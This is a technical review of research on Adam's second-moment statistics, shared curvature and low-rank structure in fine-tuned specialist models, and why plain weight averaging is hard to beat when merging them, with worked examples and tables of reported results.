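Fitting the logarithm of v counts small and large values equally. Ding (2026), in *A Mesoscopic View of Transformer Weights Through Row and Column Scale Fields*, did this for a Llama-style model with 70 million weights, at five points early in its pretraining. One row term plus one column term explained 92% of the variance in the typical matrix and 76% in the worst. Ding trained the model from scratch, so the result shows that bands appear without fine-tuning, at least in a small model, though it comes from only one run.

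Other work on optimisers also finds that v has a simple structure. *MLorc* (2025) fine-tuned RoBERTa on four small language tasks and found that a few singular values dominated Adam's running averages on all of them. In *AdamPM* (2026), the second moment had a much lower effective rank than the gradient throughout training. The optimiser Adafactor relies on this structure and keeps only row and column averages. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026) points out that this is less expressive than keeping all of v.

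Replacing the full second moment with a rank-one version hurts pretraining more than fine-tuning. In *DyKAF* (2025), the two versions did about equally well when fine-tuning Qwen3-8B, but the rank-one version had a higher validation loss throughout pretraining of a model with 124 million weights. *DyKAF* attributes this difference to richer gradients in pretraining. Fine-tuning might therefore make the bands cleaner, although the two experiments also differ in model size, and fine-tuning may simply be less sensitive to crude step sizes.

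### Activations inherited from the base model

The column factors are average squared activations, so specialists with similar activations should have bright columns in the same places. A few activations are extremely large. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) ran a short text through Llama 2 7B and found up to four among the roughly 40,000 values in a layer's output. The largest was about 2,600, and the median was 0.2. These large activations always fell in entries 1415 and 2533 of the 4,096-entry token vector, and only on the starting token and the first full stop or line break.

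These values barely depend on the text, and the model uses them as constants. When Sun and colleagues replaced them with their averages, mean accuracy on five benchmarks stayed at 68.9%. Setting the values to zero reduced it to 36.8%.

A rough calculation shows how one such token could brighten a column. A Llama layer divides each token's vector by its root mean square, so the squared entries then average 1. For a starting token with entries of 2,622 and 1,547, their squares after this division are about 3,000 and 1,060. That token would raise the larger entry's average square from about 1 to about 4 in a text of 1,000 tokens, and to about 31 in a text of 100. This assumes that the output errors are as large on the starting token as elsewhere, and it ignores a learned gain that the layer applies to each entry.

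Fine-tuning usually preserves these activations. Sun and colleagues found largely the same values and positions after instruction fine-tuning, with the mixture-of-experts model Mixtral as an exception. *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the base and instruct versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B both peak at 7,968. Longer adaptation can change these activations more. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which also processes images, peaks at 8,256, while the text-only Qwen2.5-7B peaks at 13,248.

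Ordinary activations also survive fine-tuning well enough for later layers to use them. *Representational Inertia* (2026) reports that, from the middle layers on, a fine-tuned copy could still process activations inserted from its base model as the base model would. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* reports a cosine above 0.96 between activations before and after fine-tuning, which also suggests they are preserved. But a few huge entries can keep a cosine high even if the rest of the vector changes, so this result is weak evidence about the columns with smaller activations.

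Ding's run offers more direct evidence that columns follow activations. The gate and up matrices multiply the same vector, and their column factors already agreed almost perfectly at step 200. The attention and feed-forward layers of a block receive different vectors, although their entries are numbered the same way. The column factors of these layers correlated strongly at step 800 but hardly at all by step 10,000, as the factors came to depend on the vector each matrix receives.

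However, large activations can't be the whole explanation. They occur in the token vector, which the query, key, value, gate and up matrices receive, while the output and down matrices receive vectors from inside their own layer. Ding found that the row factor explained more of the pattern than the column factor even in the query and key matrices and, to a lesser degree, in gate and up. Matching rows require matching output errors, which depend on all the later layers.

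The specialists also inherit those later layers, so the base model could still be the source of the shared pattern. Its large weights may also contribute. In image classifiers, *Connecting Parameter Magnitudes and Hessian Eigenspaces at Scale using Sketched Methods* (2025) found that the directions of highest curvature overlap with the largest weights far more than expected by chance. If this holds for language models, two lightly fine-tuned specialists would have similar curvature partly because they share nearly the same large weights.

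### What the architecture can fix

The row-times-column formula applies to any network built from weight matrices, so the architecture explains why bands exist, but mostly not where they fall. Reordering the 4,096 entries of the token vector consistently throughout a model would leave its outputs unchanged, and Adam would train it in the same way, so the design doesn't favour entry 1415 over entry 2070. Mixtral's token vectors are the same length as Llama 2 7B's, but its massive activations are in entries 2070 and 3398.

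The query and key matrices are an exception. Llama models encode a token's position by rotating pairs of query and key entries, each pair at its own frequency, which gives each row within an attention head a fixed role. Ding trained pairs of small models that differed only in which rows received which frequency. In the pair Ding reports in detail, the two models' patterns of row growth correlated at 0.98 when rows were matched by frequency, but at only 0.01 (query) and 0.06 (key) when matched by row number. Separately trained models of three sizes also had similar patterns when matched by frequency, with correlations of 0.88 to 0.96. These results are for the weights, not v, but they suggest that some query and key bands could match even between unrelated models.

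There is older evidence that separately trained networks have similar curvature. In *Dissecting Hessian*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2020) trained image classifiers from different random starting weights and compared each layer's directions of highest curvature. These directions overlapped strongly, even though the networks' final weights were nearly at right angles to each other.

They explain the pattern with the same kind of factoring. A layer's Hessian is approximately an output part combined with an input part, and the average input vector dominates the input part. Most inputs in these networks can't be negative, and two vectors of non-negative numbers tend to point in similar directions whatever they represent. For example, (1, 2, 3) and (3, 2, 1) have a cosine of 0.71, even though one is the reverse of the other.

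The overlap therefore doesn't show that the same input features matter in both networks. The values of v are never negative, so a high cosine between two second-moment matrices is also weak evidence unless it clearly exceeds the value for shuffled rows and columns. Wu and colleagues also found weaker overlap with batch normalisation, which centres a layer's inputs, and in the early layers of deeper networks.

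Two follow-ups help separate the roles of architecture and data. *Depth, Not Data* (2026) proves that, in deep linear networks, depth alone can split the Hessian's eigenvalues into a few large ones and a bulk of smaller ones. *Explaining Near-Zero Hessian Eigenvalues Through Approximate Symmetries in Neural Networks* (2026) finds that directions a network's symmetries would otherwise make flat can still have high curvature when the inputs vary strongly along them. Both papers explain how curvature is distributed, but neither predicts that the same weight will be sensitive in two unrelated models.

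### What fine-tuning could add

Fine-tuning clearly produces some of the differences between specialists, because the mathematics and coding specialists differ much more than the two code specialists trained on the same data. It is harder to tell whether fine-tuning also produces some of the similarity. All five training sets use the same chat markers, so every example repeats the same tokens in similar positions. If Llama 3.1 8B has its large activations on starting tokens and line breaks, as Llama 2 7B does, the chat format would raise the curvature in the same columns in every run.

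The pattern could also predate the fine-tuning, at least in the precise instruction specialist. Its run was short, so its v partly reflects the base model.

### The two missing controls

Mahdavinia and colleagues' evidence doesn't include the base model's second moment on each dataset before fine-tuning, or specialists trained from a different base. Both comparisons would help identify the source of the shared curvature pattern.

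| Main source of the matching bands | Base model's v on the specialists' data | Specialist from a different base |
|---|---|---|
| Activations and weights of the base model | Bands in the same places as in the specialists | Bands in different places |
| Architecture | Bands in the same places | Bands in the same places, most likely in query and key rows |
| Fine-tuning | Bands missing or in different places | Hard to predict |

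To run the base-model control, a researcher would freeze the base weights, pass each specialist's data through the model in batches of 128, and update v as Adam does. Comparing this v with the specialist's v at each weight would show how much fine-tuning changed v.

A small sample of the data might be enough to estimate the curvature pattern. *Model Merging on Loss Landscape* (Lu, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) merged image classifiers using curvature estimates computed after training. With estimates from 0.5% of each training set, the merged models came within about 0.7 points of their accuracy with the full sets. For the mathematics data, 0.5% is about 1,670 examples, or 13 batches. If the gradients follow a bell curve around zero, an average of 13 squared gradients is typically off by about 40%, which is small next to a five-fold difference between specialists. The paper measured the accuracy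 of the merged models, not of the curvature pattern, so a careful study would use more data.

The other control needs a base with matrices of the same shape, such as Mistral 7B, whose blocks have the same dimensions as those of Llama 3.1 8B. The comparison should include the sorted row and column factors as well as their positions, because two bases could have equally strong bands in different places.

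The base-model control also matters for theory, because Moayedikia's proven limit on the harm from merging assumes that the curvature of each task's loss is at most a constant c times the base model's second-moment record. If the record stores one value per weight, the main part of c is the largest ratio of the specialist's value to the base model's. If the base has values of 100 and 1 and the specialist has 80 and 6, the ratios are 0.8 and 6, so c is at least 6. The constant becomes large when fine-tuning makes the model sensitive to a weight that hardly mattered before. With eight billion weights, the largest ratio depends only on the most extreme one, so the whole distribution of ratios would be more informative. Moayedikia also notes that c has a second part that nobody can compute from optimiser records, because it depends on how far those records are from the true Hessian.

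### Exchanging second moments between related models

Even when models share most of the pattern, the remaining differences can affect how a model learns. Takahashi, Hiwa and Hiroyasu (2026), in *Matched Specialization, Different Adaptation*, tested this with very small networks. Each network compressed two noisy signals into two numbers and then reconstructed both signals. The researchers trained one ancestor network for 100 updates, copied it, and gave the copies different training for 500 more.

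Both copies learned to favour the same signal. In the reference copy, that signal was always observed more precisely. In the other copy, errors on that signal were weighted more heavily, and the signal observed more precisely changed from batch to batch. By the end, the two copies reconstructed each signal about equally well.

Takahashi and colleagues then gave both copies the same ten updates favouring the other signal. The reference copy's error on the newly favoured signal fell from 0.81 to 0.57, and its error on the original signal rose from 0.40 to 0.59. The other copy's errors changed less, from 0.82 to 0.70 and from 0.40 to 0.48 respectively. The reference copy moved 0.197 further on the researchers' index of relative accuracy.

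They then repeated the ten updates after exchanging the two copies' second moments but not their weights. The difference became −0.127, so the copy that had shifted less now shifted more. Exchanging the first moments, which are running averages of the gradients, had little effect. In another group of runs, exchanging the second moments in the first layer alone reduced the difference from 0.191 to 0.012.

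Part of the effect came from the overall size of v, because Adam takes larger steps where v is small. The pattern across weights also mattered, since exchanging the patterns still reduced the difference by 0.099 after the researchers matched the average step multiplier at the start. Against a third copy, whose batches always mixed both observation conditions, the same exchange changed the difference by only 0.006, so the pattern's importance depended on how the data was arranged during training.

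Adam's step at a weight depends on the square root of v, so a five-fold difference in v between language-model specialists means a 2.2-fold difference in the step. If the published ratio of 5 already refers to the square root, the steps differ five-fold. Either way, two specialists could respond differently to the same further training even though their heatmaps look alike.

The networks in this experiment had a few hundred weights, and nobody has repeated the exchange with language models. The effect was also temporary, because the reference copy and the copy with changing batches had reached nearly the same relative accuracy by update 500. Resetting Adam before the new training brought the difference after ten updates close to zero, although a small one appeared by update 50. The same reset usually happens when someone continues training a public specialist, since most releases include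 only the weights.

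## Do specialists' updates lie in one low-rank subspace?

The updates from full fine-tuning on different data do not lie in one low-rank subspace, which is the set of all combinations of a few directions. If they did, mathematics training and code training would use the same few directions in different amounts. Each update spreads over far more directions than a small subspace could hold. The updates share some of their strongest directions, but they point almost at right angles to each other.

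This claim has two parts: each update must use few directions, and different updates must use the same ones.

### Two ways to compare updates

An update D to a weight matrix changes its output by Dx when the input is x. The singular value decomposition of D pairs input directions with output directions. For each pair, the update adds the output direction, scaled by the pair's singular value and by x's component along the input direction. A rank-one update has only one pair with a nonzero singular value.

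Subspace overlap compares the r strongest directions of two updates, usually with r = 16. Put the strongest input directions of the first update in the columns of a matrix V₁, and those of the second in V₂. Then

overlap = ‖V₁ᵀV₂‖² / r,

where the double bars are the Frobenius norm. This adds up the squared cosines between every direction in the first set and every direction in the second, then divides by r. The overlap is 1 if the two sets span the same subspace and 0 if they are at right angles. Two random subspaces overlap by r/n on average, where n is the length of the vectors, so 16 directions among 896 give 0.018. The same formula applies to the output directions.

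The signed cosine compares the updates entry by entry rather than by direction. It is the sum of the products of matching entries, divided by the product of the two Frobenius norms.

The two measures can disagree completely. Suppose mathematics training produces an update with rows (1, 0) and (0, 0), which reads the first input and writes to the first output. The table compares this update with four possible code updates.

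| Code update (rows) | Overlap of input directions | Overlap of output directions | Signed cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), (0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (−1, 0), (0, 0) | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| (0, 0), (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1), (0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0 |

In the third row, both updates read the same input but write to different outputs, so their input-side overlap is 1 although they change different weights. Full overlap on both sides doesn't guarantee that two updates are similar either. The update with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1) and the update with rows (1, 0) and (0, −1) both span every input and output direction, but their cosine is 0 because they change one weight equally and the other by opposite amounts.

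### How many directions one update uses

Altaf applied five measures of rank to the same updates, and to the difference between two random initialisations as a noise baseline. The table gives the results for updates from instruction data, each as a fraction of the maximum possible rank. The participation ratio is 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares, where a direction's share is its squared singular value divided by the sum of all the squared singular values.

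| Measure | Qwen2.5-0.5B update | Noise | SmolLM2-360M update | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singular values above 1% of the largest | 0.973 | 0.996 | 0.951 | 0.996 |
| Effective rank | 0.816 | 0.928 | 0.755 | 0.908 |
| Directions needed for 90% of the sum of squares | 0.541 | 0.716 | 0.439 | 0.659 |
| Participation ratio | 0.381 | 0.754 | 0.145 | 0.668 |
| Stable rank | 0.097 | 0.436 | 0.025 | 0.354 |

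The measures lower in the table give more weight to the strongest directions, and the updates score further below noise on them. The strongest direction holds on average 4.2% of the sum of squares in a Qwen update and 8.3% in a SmolLM2 update, compared with 0.6% and 0.5% for noise. The weaker directions together still hold most of the total.

The noise baseline is necessary because even a random matrix has a stable rank well below its maximum. For a random matrix with m rows and n columns, the stable rank is close to

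mn / (√m + √n)².

For an 896 by 896 matrix this is 224, a quarter of the maximum, so a stable rank of 224 is not by itself evidence of structure.

The third row of the table matters most for the subspace claim. An update to an 896 by 896 matrix needs roughly 480 directions to reach 90% of its sum of squares, if it matches the Qwen average. No subspace of 16 directions could hold one such update, let alone the updates of many specialists. Altaf reports that Biderman and colleagues found that full fine-tuning needs a rank 10 to 100 times higher to reach 90% than the ranks typically used in LoRA, a less resource-intensive form of fine-tuning that restricts each update to a low rank in advance.

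Fine-tuning typically produces updates with a few strong directions. Fine-tuning Qwen on instruction data, Wikipedia text and Python code gave stable ranks of 0.097, 0.093 and 0.094, and a second run on each changed the value by at most 0.0014. Wikipedia text with scrambled word order gave the most concentrated updates on both Qwen and SmolLM2, and on SmolLM2 a single direction held 21% of the update's sum of squares. Released models' updates also look concentrated compared with noise, but those of the three large Qwen specialists are among the less concentrated. Their stable ranks are between 0.19 and 0.20, a little under half the value for noise.

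Updates with nearly the same spectrum can still use different directions, so the second part of the claim needs its own measurement.

### Shared directions without shared changes

Altaf's runs used the same optimiser settings and about the same number of tokens for every kind of data. When Altaf ran the same kind of data twice, the second run used a different random seed and sample of examples. Altaf compared the 16 strongest output directions of two updates in each attention and feed-forward matrix, then averaged the results over the matrices.

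| Pair of updates | Qwen overlap | Qwen cosine | SmolLM2 overlap | SmolLM2 cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction data, two runs | 0.32 | 0.189 | 0.51 | 0.420 |
| Wikipedia, two runs | 0.30 | 0.080 | 0.49 | 0.329 |
| Code, two runs | 0.26 | 0.083 | 0.34 | 0.337 |
| Instruction data and Wikipedia | 0.22 | 0.006 | 0.13 | 0.004 |
| Instruction data and code | 0.20 | 0.003 | 0.12 | 0.004 |
| Wikipedia and code | 0.20 | 0.004 | 0.12 | 0.003 |
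| Wikipedia and the same text scrambled | 0.21 | 0.068 | 0.18 | 0.100 |
| Chance | 0.04 | 0 | 0.02 | 0 |

Updates from different data overlap four to six times more than chance, but their cosines are between 0.003 and 0.006. Two random updates to an 896 by 896 matrix typically have a cosine about 0.001 away from zero. The measured cosines are therefore distinguishable from chance when averaged over many matrices, but they are far too small to mean that the two kinds of training changed the weights in the same way.

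Altaf concludes that the overlap reflects directions that fine-tuning uses in general. One candidate is a direction that makes frequent tokens more likely. In the later layers of Qwen, the strongest output direction of the down matrix's update often correlated with token frequency in the instruction, code and scrambled-text runs. Altaf treats this only as a pattern, because the test covered many layers and runs without correcting for multiple comparisons.

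Qwen's strongest directions seem to depend less on the subject of the data than SmolLM2's do. On Qwen, runs on different kinds of data overlap about two thirds as much as two runs on the same kind. On SmolLM2, they overlap only about a quarter to two fifths as much. Even two runs on the same kind of data have an overlap well below 1, so random variation and the choice of examples change many of the top 16 directions.

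The chance level varies between matrices. On Qwen, the key and value matrices have 128 outputs, so 16 random directions overlap by 0.125. The feed-forward gate and up matrices have 4,864 outputs and a chance level of 0.003. An average overlap of 0.20 could come from moderate overlap everywhere or from high overlap in a few kinds of matrix.

The two Qwen instruction runs shared 19% of their examples, which may have raised their cosine to 0.189. But the two Wikipedia runs shared only 1% and still had a cosine of 0.080, so agreement doesn't require repeated text.

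Preference training shows a limitation of the overlap measure. Altaf continued training the Qwen instruction model with direct preference optimisation, which uses pairs of answers to teach the model to favour the better one. For a control, Altaf swapped the better and worse answers in a random half of the pairs, leaving no consistent preference to learn. On held-out pairs, the properly trained model preferred the better answer 65% of the time, compared with 51% for the control.

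The first real run's update overlapped with the control's by 0.27 and with the second real run's by 0.28, so overlap alone does not distinguish learning a preference from learning none. The cosine was 0.084 between the two real runs, 0.040 between the first real run and the control, and 0.001 between the second real run and the control. The first real run and the control used the same pairs, while the second real run shared 16% of them, so shared data explains part of the difference between 0.040 and 0.001.

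Altaf's experiments used models with at most half a billion weights and did not include a mathematics specialist. Their main strength is using the same training recipe across subjects, which is rare among released models.

### Eight image classifiers from one base

Xia (2026) made similar measurements for image models in *Joint Null-Space Projection for Data-Free Model Merging*, comparing eight specialists fine-tuned from CLIP, a model trained on matching images and captions. The specialists classify handwritten digits, house numbers, traffic signs, satellite images, aerial photographs, textures, cars and scenes. Xia used the 16 strongest input directions of each update.

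The overlap between two specialists averaged 0.179, compared with about 0.021 by chance in a matrix with 768 inputs, and ranged from 0.130 to 0.338 across pairs. Eight language models fine-tuned from RoBERTa-large averaged 0.142, about nine times chance. High overlap therefore appears in three language models and one image model, on the input side in Xia's study and on the output side in Altaf's.

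The CLIP updates had an average cosine of 0.083, at least ten times what Altaf found between different kinds of text and about the same as between two Qwen runs on Wikipedia. Some of the image tasks are closely related, such as the two kinds of digits, but Xia doesn't test whether that explains the difference. A cosine of 0.083 is still small, since projecting one update onto the other would keep less than 1% of the first update's sum of squares.

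Xia also measured how much of one specialist's update lies in the input directions that the other seven use most. This comes closer to testing for a common subspace, because the directions are found without the update being tested. The other seven specialists provide up to 7 × 16 = 112 directions. On average, these contained 61% of an update's Frobenius norm, or roughly 37% of its sum of squares. In a matrix with 768 inputs, 112 random directions would contain 112/768, or 15%, of the sum of squares.

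The other specialists' directions therefore capture more than twice as much of the update as expected by chance, but less than half of it. With 64 directions from each specialist, the share of the norm rose to 85%, or about 72% of the sum of squares, but the combined set could then include 448 of the 768 available directions, more than half.

These tasks also differ in how much their updates overlap with the others'. The digit specialist's update had 71.5% of its norm inside the others' 112 directions, and the car specialist's had 51.4%. Xia collected these measurements to design a merging method, and notes that overlap doesn't show whether two specialists compete for a direction or both benefit from it.

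### How the universal subspace method works

Kaushik and colleagues base their much broader claim, that networks with one architecture share the same few directions, on a method with five steps:

1. Take the matrix for one layer from every model and stack the matrices together.
2. Compute the average of each input entry's weights over all rows and all models, and subtract it.
3. Find the directions along which the remaining rows vary most.
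4. Keep the smallest number of directions that explains a chosen share of the variance, such as 90%.
5. Rebuild each model from its coefficients along those directions, and test it.

With a single set of directions, as here, this is principal component analysis. The method can also find directions on the output side.

The paper applies these steps to several collections of models. They provide different kinds of evidence.

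| Collection | Where the models started | Result after rebuilding |
|---|---|---|
| 500 LoRAs for Mistral 7B | One instruction-tuned base | Score on nine unseen tasks 72.3, against 73.7 for the original LoRAs |
| About 500 vision transformers | Various public models | 94.1% accuracy on seen tasks against 94.4%, and 87.8% on unseen tasks against 91.3% |
| 9 ResNet-50 image classifiers | Separate random weights | 80.85% on unseen tasks at a 95% variance threshold, against 81.00% |
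| 20 generators of 3D shapes | Separate random weights | Average error against the true shape 0.087, against 0.051 |

The paper also analyses 50 fine-tuned Llama 3 8B models, 177 GPT-2 models and eight Flan-T5 models, and finds that a few directions explain most of the variance. The GPT-2 collection is less varied than its size suggests, because dozens of its models are versions of GPT2SP from the same publisher.

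The paper's theory supports a weaker claim than the one in its title. The main theorem assumes that tasks come from one fixed distribution and that training closely recovers each task's ideal predictor. Under these assumptions, the strongest shared directions estimated from T tasks approach the true ones, with an error that shrinks like 1/√T. The estimate is more stable when there is a large gap between the last eigenvalue kept and the next. The theorem does not prove that the remaining eigenvalues are small, which a low-rank subspace would require. Kaushik and colleagues state that the analysis "does not prove universality" for the networks they study and leave that question to the experiments.

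A second theorem does imply that separately trained networks end up with similar subspaces, but it assumes that training selects the strongest directions of each layer's inputs. According to the paper, nobody has shown that this assumption holds for general nonlinear networks.

### What the centring step leaves in

The second step of the method causes a serious problem for fully fine-tuned models. Each specialist's matrix is the base weights W0 plus an update D, so every matrix in the stack contains W0. The method subtracts only one average per input entry, which removes almost nothing of W0 because weights usually average close to zero. The analysis then finds directions that fit the repeated copies of W0 and may barely capture the updates.

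Suppose a base matrix has rows (10, 0, 0) and (−10, 0, 0). Mathematics training adds (0, 1, 0) and (0, −1, 0), and code training adds (0, 0, 1) and (0, 0, −1). The two updates have a cosine of 0, and their input directions don't overlap at all. Stacking the two specialists gives four rows:

- (10, 1, 0) and (−10, −1, 0) from the mathematics specialist
- (10, 0, 1) and (−10, 0, −1) from the code specialist

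Every column already averages zero, so centring changes nothing. The direction (1, 0.05, 0.05) now explains 402 of the total sum of squares of 404, or 99.5%. Rebuilding either specialist from that direction gives the same rows, (10, 0.5, 0.5) and (−10, −0.5, −0.5). The high percentage makes the specialists appear to share a one-dimensional subspace, but that direction captures none of the differences between the mathematics and code models.

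Subtracting the base weights first gives the right answer because it leaves only the updates. These span two directions, each accounting for half of their sum of squares.

Real updates are often small enough for this to matter. An update that is 10% of the size of the base weights and orthogonal to them contributes about 1% of the sum of squares, so a 95% threshold could discard nearly all of it. The problem is smaller for specialists like the Qwen mathematics and code models, whose updates are about as large as their base weights or larger.

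Kaushik and colleagues' theory applies to weights after subtracting the average model, entry by entry, which removes the common base. Their algorithm uses a weaker centring, which they list as one of three ways it departs from the theory. But their plots compare the variance curves with a reference line for models that have learned independent directions. That is the wrong comparison for fine-tuned copies of one base, because nobody would expect the copies' weights to be independent.

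The variance curves for the Llama, GPT-2 and Flan-T5 collections are therefore weak evidence about whether the updates share a subspace. A steep spectrum in the base weights would make the curves steep even if every update used different directions.

The accuracy of the rebuilt vision transformers is better evidence, because a model that lost its update might also lose its skill. However, if many of the public models came from a few popular pretrained checkpoints, their common weights would help determine the shared directions. Each model also presumably kept its own classifier, since the analysis excludes the first and last layers, whose shapes depend on the task. A classifier can often work reasonably well on features from the base model. Rebuilding each model with the collection's average weights and its own classifier would show how much accuracy comes from the base alone.

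Rebuilding lowered scores by 0.3 points for models of seen tasks, whose weights had helped determine the 16 directions, and by 3.5 points for five models of unseen tasks, whose weights had not. If the 16 directions were universal, the two losses should be similar. The difference is suggestive but not conclusive, because the unseen group is small and its scores have uncertainties of 1.5 and 2.1 points.

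### Models that share no base

Models trained from separate random weights avoid the centring problem and also test the broader claim that the starting point doesn't matter. The nine ResNet-50 classifiers learned from very different images, including natural photographs, faces and medical scans. But Kaushik and colleagues treated each filter as one row, and in almost every layer a ResNet-50 filter is a three-by-three grid of weights or a single weight. In those layers, the method therefore looked for shared directions in a space of at most nine dimensions.

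A few patterns would be expected to describe most three-by-three grids, since image filters are often smooth. At the 60% variance threshold, the adapted models had 1.28 million coefficients. A standard ResNet-50 has about 1.26 million three-by-three filters, so the method used roughly one pattern per filter. Models rebuilt directly at this threshold reached only 56.7% accuracy on unseen tasks, compared with 81.0% for the originals. Accuracy rose to 77.9% at the 80% threshold.

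This result shows that separately trained networks use similar small patterns, but not that they read the same directions of their activations, which is the kind of sharing that matters for a transformer's matrices. The order of the entries in a token vector is arbitrary, so separate pretraining runs are also unlikely to give the same entries the same role.

The 3D generators are a closer match because the method works on their whole matrices. Each model started from its own random weights and learned one shape. Rebuilding them with a 95% threshold raised the average error against the true shapes by about 70%, and the error varied widely between shapes. Good performance at 95% would not by itself establish a low-rank subspace, because a strict threshold can keep many directions.

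### Do LoRAs share their input directions?

LoRA updates contain no base weights, so the 500 Mistral LoRAs are the paper's cleanest evidence about fine-tuning. LoRA leaves the base weights frozen and learns the update as a product,

D = BA,

where A has r rows and B has r columns. The rows of A are the input directions that the update reads, and the columns of B are the output directions it writes. The 500 LoRAs have r = 16, and each learned a different language task. Kaushik and colleagues stacked all the A matrices, found their strongest directions, and did the same for B.

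They report that 16 or fewer directions hold most of the information in every layer. Models rebuilt from the strongest directions did well on both seen and unseen tasks, while those rebuilt from the leftover directions did far worse. This control rules out the possibility that any set of directions would work.

Other results suggest that the common subspace has more than 16 dimensions. On nine unseen tasks, the rebuilt LoRAs scored as follows on ROUGE-L, which measures how closely an answer matches the wording of a reference answer.

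| LoRAs used to find the directions | Score on unseen tasks |
|---|---|
| 50 | 55.8 |
| 150 | 66.1 |
| 250 | 71.9 |
| 450 | 72.3 |
| Original LoRAs, without rebuilding | 73.7 |

If every LoRA used the same 16 directions, 50 LoRAs should be enough to find them. The steady rise up to 250 LoRAs suggests that new tasks often use directions that smaller collections lack. The comparison also omits the base model's score without a LoRA, so it isn't clear how much of the 55.8 came from the LoRAs.

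The reported storage saving also suggests that Kaushik and colleagues kept many more than 16 common directions. For a matrix with 4,096 inputs, the 500 A matrices together have 8,000 rows. Storing 16 common directions and 16 coefficients per row would take about 170 times less space, but they report a saving of 19 times.

LoRA initialization could also create similarity. Developers usually set B to zero and fill A with random numbers. The gradient of A is proportional to B, so A starts to change only after B has changed. If all 500 runs used the same random seed, their A matrices started with the same 16 rows, and an analysis of A would find 16 shared directions even before training. Kaushik and colleagues refer readers to the LoRAs' creators for training details. Shared initialization can't explain similarity between B matrices, which start at zero. Its effect on A would be easy to test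 with runs from different seeds.

LoRA researchers disagree about how much alignment to expect. In *HydraLoRA*, Tian, Shi and colleagues (2024) found that A matrices trained separately on different data tended to become similar, while the B matrices stayed distinct. They built a LoRA variant with one shared A and several Bs. If their finding holds, LoRAs read similar input directions but write to different output directions, as in the third row of the earlier table, so their updates can have high input overlap and a cosine near zero.

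Stoica, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) found in *Model merging with SVD to tie the Knots* that LoRA specialists are less well aligned with each other than fully fine-tuned specialists are. This doesn't contradict the finding of similar A matrices, because the products BA can still differ. Altaf mentions a possible reason for the weaker alignment. Shuttleworth and colleagues found that LoRA adds strong new directions to the weights that full fine-tuning does not, and new directions are less likely to match between specialists than inherited ones. Full fine-tunes can be poorly aligned too, since Altaf's own on different data had cosines close to zero.

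Comparisons of A and B separately have one more weakness, which Kaushik and colleagues acknowledge. The same update has many factorisations, because for any invertible matrix R,

BA = (BR)(R⁻¹A).

For example, multiplying A by 10 and dividing B by 10 leaves the specialist unchanged. Changing R can't alter which directions A spans, but it can alter how strongly each one counts in the analysis, so two identical specialists could produce different variance curves. Kaushik and colleagues point out that running the same analysis on the product BA would avoid this. The products would also be directly comparable with the updates of full fine-tunes, using overlap on both sides and the signed cosine.

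## Does shared curvature explain why averaging specialists works?

Shared curvature doesn't explain why averaging specialists works, because two specialists can have identical curvature and still produce a useless average. It could explain why merges that use curvature rarely beat a plain average, but the support for this is weak, since poor curvature estimates could produce the same test results.

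### The argument step by step

Mahdavinia and colleagues ask why linear averaging, the plain mean of the specialists' weights, is so hard to beat. Their answer has four steps:

1. Near each specialist, the loss on its own task is roughly a bowl, and Adam's v shows how steep the bowl is along each weight.
2. The best merge counts each specialist's value of a weight in proportion to its curvature there.
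3. Specialists from one base have nearly the same curvature.
4. The best merge is therefore close to the plain mean.

They conclude that linear merging is already "implicitly curvature-aware", noting that Fisher-weighted averaging, which uses curvature explicitly, gave no gain over the plain mean in their tests.

The second step follows from the parabola picture of the loss. Suppose a weight has the value w₁ in one specialist and w₂ in another, with curvatures h₁ and h₂. At a merged value w, the two losses together rise by

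½ · h₁ · (w − w₁)² + ½ · h₂ · (w − w₂)².

This total is smallest at

w = (h₁w₁ + h₂w₂) / (h₁ + h₂).

If the mathematics specialist has the value 1 with curvature 3, and the code specialist has the value 2 with curvature 1, the best merged value is 1.25. If the curvatures are equal, they cancel and the best value is the mean, 1.5. The same cancellation works for any number of specialists and for full curvature matrices, as long as every specialist has the same curvature.

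Matena and Raffel (2022), in *Merging Models with Fisher-Weighted Averaging*, derive the same formula from probability. They treat each trained model as the centre of a bell-shaped distribution over plausible weights, then look for the weights most probable under all the distributions together. These are the plain mean if every distribution is equally wide in every direction, and the Fisher-weighted average if the distributions are narrower along weights with high Fisher information. Their formula also has a coefficient for each model, so a user can count some models more than others.

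### What equal curvature leaves unexplained

Suppose a weight has a curvature of 100 in both specialists. If its values are 0.98 and 1.02, using their mean of 1 raises each specialist's loss by 0.02. If its values are 0 and 2, the mean is also 1 but raises each loss by 50. The plain mean is the best possible merge in both cases, but only the first merged model would still work.

Lu and colleagues prove a general version of this point by bounding the average rise in loss after a merge. The main term in the bound is the spread of the specialists' updates, weighted by curvature. Even when all the curvatures are equal, this term is positive unless the updates agree along every direction that affects the loss. Shared curvature therefore helps determine which average is best, but how good that average is depends on how far apart the specialists are along those directions.

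A merge can also succeed without shared curvature. If a weight's curvatures in two specialists are 0.01 and 0.05, they differ five-fold, but a small change to the weight barely affects either loss. The max-min ratio is the same for this weight as for one whose curvatures also differ five-fold but are large enough for a small change to matter.

### How similar is similar enough?

Mahdavinia and colleagues found that the specialists' curvatures were similar but not equal. Their method, OTA, weights each specialist by the square root of v, which brings the shares closer to an even split than weighting by v would. The table shows how the curvature ratio affects a merge of two specialists. The last column divides the rise in combined loss at the plain mean by the smallest rise that any merged value could give. For a curvature ratio of r, this is (1 + r)²/(4r).

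| Curvature ratio | Shares under Fisher weighting | Shares under OTA weighting | Rise in loss at the plain mean ÷ smallest possible rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.50 and 0.50 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.67 and 0.33 | 0.59 and 0.41 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 0.83 and 0.17 | 0.69 and 0.31 | 1.8 |
| 25 | 0.96 and 0.04 | 0.83 and 0.17 | 6.8 |

At a two-fold ratio, the plain mean is almost as good as the best merge, so the argument holds without exact equality. At a five-fold ratio, the plain mean does nearly twice the unavoidable damage, and at 25-fold it is clearly the wrong choice. The published limit of 5 in layer 11 could correspond to either of the last two rows, depending on whether it refers to v or its square root. The argument therefore depends on the typical ratio, which the paper doesn't give.

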